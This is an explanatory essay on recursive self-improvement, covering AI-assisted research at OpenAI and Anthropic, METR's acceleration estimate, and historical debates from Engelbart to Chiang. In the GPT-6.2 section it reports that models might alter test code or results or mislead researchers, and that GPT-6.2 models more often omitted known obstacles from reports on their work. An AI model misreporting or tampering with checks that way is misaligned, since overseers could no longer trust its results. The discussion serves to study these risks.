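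How hard this work would be without computers depends on the size of the network. The first layer of the game network has 16,000 weights, and the heatmap requires squaring each of them. At ten seconds each, that takes about 44 hours, so a patient person could draw the heatmap by hand. Squaring Qwen's 800 million weights once would take more than 250 years without a break. Astra's repair also required running the model on whole batches of problems.

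### From a smaller model to itself

Some observers saw the Qwen repair as a step towards an AI that edits its own weights. Astra carried out the middle four of the six steps in self-improvement: it found the fault, traced it to something it could change, found a change and tested it. But the process was not recursive, because the repair improved Qwen without making Astra any better at editing.

Scale is an obvious problem, because the networks Astra edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra itself. Astra might still be able to examine a much larger network's weights, since it used Python to examine Qwen's, which were also too numerous to read as text. Testing is likely to be harder to scale up, because running a model thousands of times larger on the same practice problems would take roughly thousands of times as much computation. Qwen also had a conspicuous fault that its makers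 had already described, and an AI at the frontier may not have one that is so easy to find or fix.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a preprint from the same month, studies self-editing directly. In one test, a model works on a damaged copy of itself. This test is useful because the undamaged weights are a known target, but complete success only returns the model to its original trained state.

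## AI laboratories that use AI to build AI

An AI laboratory can use each new model to help build the next one, whereas repairing Qwen didn't make Astra any better at editing. The self-improving system is then the whole laboratory, including its researchers, AI agents and computers. A laboratory can change much more than Eurisko or the Darwin Gödel Machine could, including the training data, the training code and the design of the model. Its self-improvement is also much harder to study, because nobody can rerun the process without AI for comparison and the company keeps most of the records private.

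### The steps people still perform

In a hypothetical round of AI-assisted development, a laboratory's newest model tends to stop before finishing long programming tasks. A researcher suspects that the training data contains too few of them and asks several AI agents to investigate. The agents write code that generates longer tasks, start twenty small training runs, fix the ones that crash and chart the results. The researcher then decides whether the new data really helps and whether to use it in the next full-sized training run, which costs far more than all the small ones combined.

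OpenAI described a similar division of labour in September 2026, when it announced that it had an automated "research intern". It meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company sorted its coding agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating findings. The agents' share of the work grew between January and August, but they rarely did high-level planning. People still set priorities, assessed results and decided whether to develop or release a system.

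AI agents now do much of the work of tracing failures, making changes and running tests. People mostly decide which problems are worth solving and make the final judgment on whether a change helped.

OpenAI also reports that its research organisation logs 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour. In June, the agents' total was still below the human one. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 worth a day at public prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth.

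These figures measure effort rather than results, so an agent that spends a workday on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that finds an important bug. The number of experiments per researcher comes closer to measuring results. It reached a record in August, but OpenAI acknowledged that researchers had also gained more computing power. Help Net Security adds that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

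### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Its staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon stop it.

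The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw: test scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and surveys in which employees estimated how much AI helped them. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though the most sensitive topics were off limits. It worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration of AI R&D.

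METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

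METR had good reason to expect a smaller effect. According to its summary, which appears in German as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growth in compute. A clear speed-up would therefore probably require a remarkable increase in something else, such as AI labour. Most METR staff on the project now accept the twofold estimate, but they still disagree about the evidence.

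Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration comes mainly from people working with AI, not from AI working alone, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view: AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

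### Where the twofold estimate comes from

The main public evidence is a single index. The Epoch Capabilities Index, created by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. METR found that Anthropic's models gained points 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

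If Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on the index (an invented number), they now gain about 19. In the past year, they gained about as many points as they used to gain in two. This doesn't make them 1.9 times as capable, because a point has no meaning outside the index.

The result depends partly on models that nobody outside the company can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at the released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

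Anthropic had estimated a lower speed-up, of 1.5 or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR said its figure was higher because it had included newer models. The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 within weeks could mean that progress is still accelerating, but it also shows how much adding a few models can change the estimate.

A faster rate of progress doesn't show that AI caused the speed-up, so METR looked at other explanations. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Steady growth in compute can help sustain the usual rate of progress, but compute would have to grow faster than before to explain a speed-up.

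If AI accounts for the estimated 80 per cent of the acceleration, it contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 gain from 1 to 1.9. On this simple reading, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before even if its use of AI had added nothing. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Employees reported much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers and individual gains are not the same as gains for the whole company.

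AI can speed up individual researchers much more than the company as a whole if they still have to wait for experiments to run. Suppose a project takes ten days, of which five are a researcher's own work and five are spent waiting. If AI makes the researcher 12 times as fast but the wait stays the same, the work shrinks to about 0.4 days and the project takes 5.4 days, so it goes about 1.85 times as fast. A twelvefold gain for individuals is therefore compatible with a twofold gain for the company, though this doesn't show that the employees' figure is accurate.

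### Why the true figure could be lower or higher

The AECI mostly covers tasks with answers that a computer can check. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that companies now train their models on this kind of task. They use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Models trained this way should improve quickly at mathematics and programming, but may not improve as quickly at work that a computer cannot grade.

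METR lists the same problem among its reasons for possibly overestimating the acceleration. It is less serious for recursive self-improvement than for claims about intelligence in general, because much of AI research is programming and many experiments produce numerical results. But AI research also involves choosing what to investigate, and the index provides little evidence about whether models are improving at that.

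The starting rate may also have been unusually slow. METR thinks this is possible for Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025, and a slow baseline would exaggerate any later speed-up. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on a later OpenAI release, thezvi suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up. It used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's original index, and the two companies' best models are now almost level. A company that is behind can gain quickly by adding resources or shifting its focus, even if its AI has not become any better at research.

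New training methods may explain some of the change too. Epoch AI found strong evidence on three of four measures that AI progress had sped up since 2023. The acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their scores jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Anthropic's baseline period includes months before it had any reasoning models, so some of the later speed-up could come from a method that people invented. Epoch's analysis can't settle this, because it covers the whole industry and several other curves fitted each measure well.

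METR's estimate could also be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data, and increasing automation of research could speed up progress again. Growth in the AECI had also sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world effects. METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in this finding.

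### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely and tell readers which ones depended on missing evidence. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

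McCandlish accepted that the deletions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the methods behind the speed-up. But the 80 per cent estimate is the part that most needs checking, and outsiders can check it against little more than the index, the finding about compute and the surveys.

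Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its research is accelerating. Salvaggio says METR has close ties to the industry. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes donations but no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. The finding was also somewhat inconvenient for Anthropic. In September, while METR was still collecting data that showed the company speeding up, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down.

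### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company accepted into its shared programs in May 2026. The share of code an AI writes is a poor guide to the share of research it does. Compilers, the programs that translate programming languages into machine instructions, have produced nearly all machine code for decades. They made programmers much more productive, but programmers still decided what to program.

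The amount of code is a little more informative. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to work out what this implies about a researcher's total output. One standard formula in economics gives an idea of how such a calculation works:

output = code^s × other work^(1 − s)

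The weight of coding in research, *s*, is between 0 and 1. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^s. That factor is 2 if *s* is one third and about 2.8 if *s* is one half.

Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers under every model he considered. His conclusion assumes that each line of code is as useful as one from before 2025, and the gain would be smaller if agents write longer programs for the same job. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude has checked his mathematics but no other human has. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output wouldn't necessarily double the pace of progress, since the experiments still have to run.

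Anthropic also estimates how much of its research and development Claude "leads". In September it put the share at 26 per cent for August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and commentators have already extrapolated the trend to full automation. People still supervised the work that Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so its AI helped to assess its own progress. The figure could be consistent with METR's finding that AI mostly assists, because Claude could lead many well-defined projects while people made the most important contributions.

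METR has criticised Anthropic's use of such evidence before. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, which assessed the dangers from its models, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR saw problems with the staff survey's sample size and with the detail and framing of its questions, and its own earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. METR also thought that the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

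The next risk report came out in August. METR compared the public version with a private one and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR said she thought Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. In his response to METR, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood in relation to that policy.

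### GPT-6.2 Astra's "High" rating

OpenAI rates its models against thresholds instead of estimating a rate of progress. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document that accompanied the release on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released outside the company that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Sol doesn't meet it, and neither did any of the GPT-5.6 models, released earlier in the year.

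The thresholds come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The 2025 version defined a High model as one that helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, Critical, meant fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be completing a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

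OpenAI used five tests, which thezvi quotes from the system card:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
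| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model at one task, with limited time and compute |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on competition data and make accurate predictions |

The first two tests form an initial stage, and the other three a second stage. These tests resemble parts of AI research much more closely than a general programming benchmark does. In NanoGPT and PostTrainBench Lite, the model does to a small language model roughly what a laboratory does to a large one. But someone else chose the goal of every test. The model never has to decide which question is worth a month of a laboratory's computing power, or notice that it was given the wrong question.

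Thezvi took a very large jump in Astra's NanoGPT score as a sign of how quickly AI can go from little help with a task to a lot. He also noticed unexplained drops in some other scores. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, Astra was only slightly ahead of Sol, even though the two models fall on different sides of the High threshold. A broad index can evidently miss differences that matter for research, which is another reason to be careful with METR's figure of 1.9.

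OpenAI is also concerned that such a model could undermine the research it helps with. The system card describes how a model might alter test code or results, produce unsuitable training data, or mislead researchers about an experiment. These changes could look like ordinary work and affect later models. Lenat had the same problem with H59, the heuristic that claimed credit for other rules' discoveries, but in a laboratory it would be much harder to find by reading through the results each morning. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. A researcher who relies on such reports may keep a change that doesn't help.

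### Good engineering, rejected research

Kirgis and colleagues tested the part of research that OpenAI's five tests leave out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), they took research questions from two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave the questions, but not the papers, to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to design and run experiments to answer the questions, then interpret the results. The researchers who wrote the two papers then assessed the agents' work.

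The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. According to Salvaggio, the agents didn't use feedback well and kept trying approaches that had clearly failed. Kirgis and colleagues concluded that agents can't learn to choose hypotheses, or to recognise when to start again, simply by raising a score step by step. They repeated one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results.

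A strength of the design is that the agents couldn't have found the answers in their training data. But two papers are a small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may be hard to satisfy with a different approach to it. Salvaggio's description of the agents as having "failed spectacularly" is too strong for two cases. Both companies have released more capable models since July, and Anthropic has even more capable ones internally.

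The trial is consistent with METR's assessment. METR found that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, while Kirgis and colleagues tested agents with little human help. An agent that can build and run experiments but can't choose good ones would still be very useful to a researcher who can choose them. The trial is evidence against the idea that a laboratory could already hand the whole research loop over to its agents.

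### What "self" means when people choose the goals

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, where each pass distorts the sound until only noise is left. AI agents in a group are usually copies of one model, so he expects them to converge on the same ideas. He also cites a recent technical paper's point that every improvement loop assumes some signal can replace human judgement. He argues that nobody has a signal that good for many parts of research.

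His worry about copies has some support, since Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that most of their 30 agents failed on the same tasks. But the microphone is a poor comparison for a laboratory, because a laboratory keeps receiving new information. An experiment can show that an idea is wrong no matter how many agents agree with it, and researchers can change direction when the agents get stuck.

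At Anthropic and OpenAI today, the system that improves itself is the whole laboratory, including its people. Anthropic's researchers use each new model to help build the next, and METR believes that AI's contribution has grown over time. People decide what to build, so no model is improving itself alone, and a company that said "Claude is building Claude" would be leaving those people out.

Salvaggio's question also combines two human jobs that limit a laboratory in different ways. One is setting the overall goal, such as a model that makes fewer mistakes in long programs. People may need to do this only occasionally, and it needn't slow the work much. The delivery program, for example, could run thousands of trials under a rule that people had chosen once. A machine could keep getting better at improving itself even if people chose its goal.

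The other job, in every round, is to choose between research ideas and judge their results. As agents do the rest faster, these decisions take up a growing share of the time, and OpenAI expects the same of any task that is hard to automate. If the decisions took a tenth of the original time, the laboratory could work at most ten times as fast, even if machines did everything else instantly. To go faster, it would have to hand over the judging too, and then it would need another way to notice when an agent had failed to mention an obstacle or had altered a test.

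## Human tools that improve human thinking

AI laboratories currently speed up research mainly by giving people better tools. People did the same for thousands of years before they had computers, so humanity may be a much older self-improving system. This improvement was recursive in the strict sense only if the new tools made people better at producing the next tools, not just at growing food or building bridges.

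### Writing, numerals, printing and science

The oldest known writing, from Mesopotamia in about 3200 BC, mostly records things like grain, animals and workers' rations. Writing improved memory, because a record on clay doesn't fade and can outlast the person who made it. *Doug Engelbart*, an account of the computer pioneer, points out that people without writing could learn only what they experienced or what others told them in person. Some of the oldest tablets are lists of words that scribes copied to learn the signs, so people soon used writing to train more writers. People's attention and short-term memory stayed the same, and they could still read only one sentence at a time, however many books they had.

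Positional numerals, in which a digit's value depends on its place, improved calculation. To multiply 47 by 23, a person works out 47 × 3 = 141 and 47 × 20 = 940, then adds them to get 1,081. The method requires only the products of single digits, which a child can memorise, and it works for numbers of any length. The steps also stay on the paper, so others can check them. People who used Roman numerals generally moved counters on a board and wrote down only the result.

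Better arithmetic also led to better tools for arithmetic. In 1614 John Napier published the first tables of logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The astronomer Johannes Kepler used logarithms for his planetary tables and published his own logarithm tables in 1624. But the brain was no quicker at each step, and long calculations by hand remained slow.

Printing increased the number of people who could work on the same problem. A scribe might need months to copy a long book, and each copy introduced new mistakes. A printer in fifteenth-century Europe could make hundreds of nearly identical copies, so readers in different cities could discuss the same page and report errors for the next edition. But readers had no more time than before, and soon there were far more books than anyone could read.

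Scientific institutions also connected people, and they improved how claims were evaluated. Members of the Royal Society, which began meeting in London in 1660, watched experiments together, and from 1665 its journal let strangers criticise the results. A claim had to convince people other than its author, whereas Lenat was the only outside check on Eurisko's heuristics. The Society's members still needed years of education, and much of what they knew died with them.

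People used each of these tools to improve the tools themselves, so the process is recursive in the strict sense, though the human brain stays the same.

### Engelbart's plan to augment the intellect

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to speed this process up deliberately. His goal in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) was to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems, including ones that had seemed insoluble. He thought people already extended their abilities with four kinds of help: physical objects, language, methods and training. A person with normal abilities but no experience of modern cities would lack some of this help, and so couldn't drive through traffic or request a book from a library.

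Engelbart believed that the mind can take only small steps, and that tools for thinking work by breaking a large problem into steps of that size. Long multiplication is an example. He demonstrated the opposite effect by tying a pencil to a brick and having someone write with it. The writing was dreadful, according to *Doug Engelbart*, and Engelbart published it in a report to show what happens when people's tools for thinking get worse.

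He doubted that intelligence was what limited people's effectiveness. If he was right, people could become much more effective without any change to their brains. He expected each new aid to lead to a chain of others, and he hoped for gains comparable to those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing ships.

Engelbart's strategy was also recursive. Researchers would pursue the quickest gains first, then use their increased ability to pursue the next ones. He recommended starting with a system to help computer programmers, who could then build better versions of it. He later divided an organisation's work into three activities: A is its ordinary business, B improves A, and C improves B. In a hospital, A might be treating patients, B training staff in better treatments, and C finding out which kinds of training work. He urged organisations to invest more in C.

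His team used its own tools in its daily work. The main one was the oN-Line System (NLS). *NLS / Augment Project* (Gust, 2006) credits NLS with the first practical use of the mouse and of documents connected by links.

### Hanson's UberTool

In blog posts from November 2008, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson discussed how far such a plan could go. He defined one tool as aiding another if people use it when improving the other. Tools can also aid each other. For example, an accurate screw guides the cutting tool of a lathe, and a more accurate lathe cuts more accurate screws. Hanson thought that such mutual improvement contributes to economic growth but usually stops producing gains quickly. He counted at most three bursts of it in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

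Hanson then asked readers to imagine themselves as investors considering UberTool, a company that has found tools that are extremely good at improving each other. It plans to spend millions on them, keep the main improvements to itself, and focus on making its own tool developers more productive. Once its costs are low enough, it will emerge and dominate most industries. Even a tiny chance of success might justify investing, but Hanson asked what could convince anyone that UberTool had such a chance.

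Hanson considered Engelbart the person who had come closest to trying it. Engelbart understood very early that computers would be especially good for building tools that improve each other, and he knew in detail what they would look like. He led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, linked text and video conferencing. This head start was not enough to put his team far ahead of everyone else. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson saw no sign that the tools had made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

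He didn't think Engelbart had missed some big idea. In his view, even traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart little, because most tools also depend on thousands of small insights. These usually build up across a large community of people who make and use the tools. If UberTool kept its tools secret, it would therefore lose most of these insights, and if it shared the tools, competitors would benefit too. Either way, it could expect only a modest lead.

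Engelbart's failure is rather weak evidence for this. He never aimed to take over the world, and his funding ran out after about a decade, which limited the time for gains to compound. Hanson also doesn't measure whether the team got faster at building tools as its tools improved. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured something like this for their hyperagents.

### Why Yudkowsky blamed the brain

Yudkowsky agreed that a company like UberTool would fail, but he put much more weight on the brain. He used the letter *k* for the share of each gain that comes back as a further gain. His example is a program that speeds up its own code, like Yampolskiy's. If the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster and *k* is 0.2, the later gains are 4 per cent of the original speed, then 0.8 per cent, and so on:

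20% + 4% + 0.8% + … = 20% ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 25%

The gains fade as the loop repeats if *k* stays below 1 by some margin, and continue if *k* stays at 1 or above.

Yudkowsky thought that *k* was far below 1 for human tools, because most thinking happens in parts of the brain that no tool reaches. A word processor makes it easier to move text around, but the writer still has to come up with good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much effort goes into struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 per cent would be only 2 per cent. Engelbart had also pictured users as able as himself, and no software could make an average user that able. Yudkowsky added that his argument would not apply to a mouse that raised its user's IQ by one point with every click.

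A small group also gets most of the progress it uses from outside. If UberTool produces 1 per cent of that progress and becomes 50 per cent more productive, total progress rises by only 0.5 per cent. Yudkowsky accepted that computer mice did take over the world in one sense, but as part of ordinary economic growth.

Hanson objected that office workers with modern computers are surely over 10 per cent more productive than those of the 1950s, even at making better computer tools. He also asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive, since many innovations let people change things they couldn't usefully change before. Yudkowsky replied that most office work doesn't feed back into better tools. He doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

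Hanson has the stronger argument about the word "recursive", since a better numeral system can meet the strict definition just as a better brain can. But Yudkowsky is right that a large productivity gain means little until someone shows how much of it feeds back into further improvement. His factor of ten is only an illustration, and it assumes that the brain's share of the work stays the same. Positional numerals reduced that share for arithmetic by turning a task that took unusual talent into a routine that most people can learn. Nobody has yet found a comparable routine for having good research ideas.

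Their disagreement matters mainly for AI. Hanson asked why a small team of AI minds should succeed where UberTool would not. Yudkowsky answered that such minds could change the part that makes the improvements, and could take over work that otherwise requires thousands of engineers. Engelbart's failure can't settle the question, because both men's explanations predict it.

Anthropic now fits Hanson's description better than Engelbart's group did, since its staff use powerful unreleased models to help build the next ones. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, a much larger effect than Yudkowsky expected from a computer mouse. But Anthropic has competitors close behind, as Hanson would have predicted.

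### Chiang's argument about societies

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang extended the argument in a 2021 New Yorker essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang concluded that an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions.

In his best-known example, Chiang sees no reason to think that a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise someone else's IQ from 300 to 350, and that this second person could then take the next step. Econlib (2013) had earlier expressed a similar doubt. It conceded that we can imagine a person smart enough to make himself smarter, but argued that observation is a better guide to the world than imagination.

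Chiang believes that recursive self-improvement happens at the level of human civilisation as a whole. Scientists build on each other's work, so progress doesn't depend on any one of them becoming more intelligent. He also doubts that speed alone would achieve much. He wrote that running a program as capable as an average programmer at a hundred times human speed for a year would be like locking an average person in a room for a century with one programming task.

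The AI researcher François Chollet had made much the same argument in 2017. He argued that people's ability to solve problems comes mostly from their shared tools and knowledge, and that one superhuman AI could not build a better AI by itself, just as one person could not.

*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply to Chiang, argues that the steps he considers are too large. Someone with an IQ of 300 might not be able to produce a person with an IQ of 350, but 301 sounds easier, and fifty such steps would reach 350. The objection is reasonable, but like Good's argument, it assumes that the gains don't shrink too fast.

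The IQ scale is a problem for both sides because it ranks people against each other, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If scores followed a bell curve all the way up, the most intelligent of eight billion people would score about 195. So nobody knows what an IQ of 300 would mean, or whether the step from 300 to 350 would be large or small.

The same reply is more convincing about how people and programs differ. Nobody can attach a second brain to their own, but a company can give an AI system more computing power without understanding exactly how the system works. The comparison with a locked room also assumes that the program works alone. *Until Its Time Comes*, which accepts most of Chiang's argument, objects that AI systems develop in constant contact with people and their data.

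The best reply to Chiang accepts his premise that improvement comes from societies and adds only that a society can include machines. A laboratory of people and AI agents would qualify, and so might a large population of agents that shared their results. Chiang's argument is therefore good evidence against a single program surpassing the rest of the world while isolated from it, but much weaker against the kind of loop AI laboratories are trying to build.

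A more ambitious reply is that one system might not need a society at all. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky uses the board game Go as an example. People built up knowledge of Go over many generations, and no one could have worked it all out alone. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in three days by playing against itself. He also cites the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online. Human groups evidently gain much less from each extra brain than its size would suggest, probably because speech is such a slow way to connect brains.

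AlphaGo Zero shows that one system can surpass what a whole civilisation has learned about one subject. But a program can use the rules of Go to score any finished game exactly, with very little computation, and AI research has no evaluation method that good. A team of researchers also had to invent AlphaGo Zero's learning method, using decades of other people's work.

### How far the same brain has gone

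Human tools have brought enormous gains. MIRI points out that someone in 1517 who saw the design for an air conditioner wouldn't have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. People in 1517 had essentially the same brains as people today, which supports Engelbart's belief that intelligence was not the main limit, at least for the past five centuries.

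It is harder to tell whether tools make progress accelerate. Chollet claimed that science improves at a roughly steady rate, and Yudkowsky answered that the world economy has grown exponentially. But the economy grew partly because there were more people. The world's population was a few million before farming and about a billion in 1800, and is now more than eight billion. Farming, medicine and better tools made this growth possible, so population growth is part of the loop, but it increased the number of brains without improving individual brains.

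Chollet also argued that physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous fifty years. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but blamed bureaucracy. There were many more physicists in the later period, so each apparently contributed less on average. An unchanged brain would help explain this, because each generation has more to learn than the last. The same pattern would also appear if the easier discoveries were running out.

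Chollet said that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. To test this, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, with computers but no new physical experiments. He guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of 50, whereas making the computers a thousand times faster instead would speed it up by a factor of at most 5. Even if both guesses are wrong, it is very hard to believe that the faster researchers would make no difference.

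Before computers, humanity was already improving its ability to improve, and its tools had not reached any obvious limit. The brain affected the pace of improvement more than its direction. A printer could copy a table of logarithms in a day, but anyone who wanted to improve on it still had to spend years learning mathematics. Better teaching shortens those years somewhat, but removing them would require a different brain or a machine that can copy what it has learned.

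## Doing a computer's work by hand

Until the 1940s a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, and many thousands worked in businesses, government offices and research institutes. If a self-improving program can exist, people could try to run it by hand too, with pencil and paper. It is much easier to answer whether they could do this in principle than whether they could finish.

### Turing's clerk

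When Turing described his imaginary computing machine in 1936, he modelled it on one of these clerks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) sets out the features he considered essential. The clerk writes symbols, drawn from a finite set, in squares on paper, sees only a limited number of squares at once and changes at most one symbol in each simple step. The next step depends only on the symbols in view and on the clerk's "state of mind", and only finitely many states of mind matter. Turing argued that a machine with a paper tape could imitate all of this and so do any calculation a clerk could do by following rules.

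A program for Turing's machine is a list of exact instructions, and a person with enough paper and time can follow them without any insight. The claim that humans could reach recursive self-improvement without computers depends on this ability. Gödel objected that a mind constantly develops, so the number of its states may have no limit. But his objection concerns whether the machine can do everything a person can, which is much harder to establish than the reverse.

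A calculation can continue after the clerk doing it dies. Turing showed how to replace the clerk's state of mind with a written note that explains how to carry out one step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the paper completely determine the state of the calculation, so another clerk can continue from them.

Training a neural network consists mostly of additions and multiplications, which clerks could do by hand, rolling dice for any random choices. They could also follow a program that rewrites its own instructions, because the instructions would be symbols on paper that they could change. So if any computer program can improve itself recursively, people can in principle run it without a computer. Undecidable problems would limit them no more than they limit a computer.

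A method that a clerk could follow in principle may still take too long in practice. The truth-table test, for example, checks whether a logical formula is true in every case. Each variable can be true or false, so every extra variable doubles the number of cases. A formula with 3 variables has 8 cases, but one with 40 has about a trillion, and a clerk who checked one case a second would need about 35,000 years.

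### Following rules without understanding them

A clerk could help to train a neural network without learning anything about it. The Mathematical Tables Project, which the US government set up in New York in 1938 to give people work, shows how little the clerks need to understand. According to *Prehistory*, an account from the US standards institute NIST, the project became the largest computing organisation in the world, with about 450 staff, and produced 37 volumes of tables for functions such as logarithms.

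The mathematician Gertrude Blanch led a committee that broke each calculation down into worksheets. Most workers only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and only one or two divided. Because the workers didn't understand negative numbers, they used black and red pencils. The rules were posted on a wall sign. Black plus black made black, red plus red made red, and any sheet mixing the two colours went to another group. A separate group checked for errors, and according to an NSA history, readers found few, if any, in the published tables.

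If clerks ran a self-improving program by hand, humans would have built a self-improving machine out of people and paper. But their own minds would not have improved, and they might not understand what the machine had become. Turing's clerk therefore shows that recursive self-improvement without computers is possible in principle for a machine, but not that it is possible for human minds.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, considers whether minds have a limit of their own. He uses "universality" for the level of ability at which a learning system can improve itself without limit, by analogy with Turing's universal machine, which can run any program. But a system could be able to run any program and still learn badly. Hall also points out that a mind able to build its equal may not be able to build anything better. A faster mind may only reach the same limit sooner.

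One argument against human universality is based on chimpanzees, which can learn but will never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it. Humans may have a similar but higher limit. Hall acknowledges that many people stop making progress in mathematics, economics or music, and that Newton and Einstein supposedly saw things that ordinary people never could. Designing a self-improving mind might be beyond everyone in the same way.

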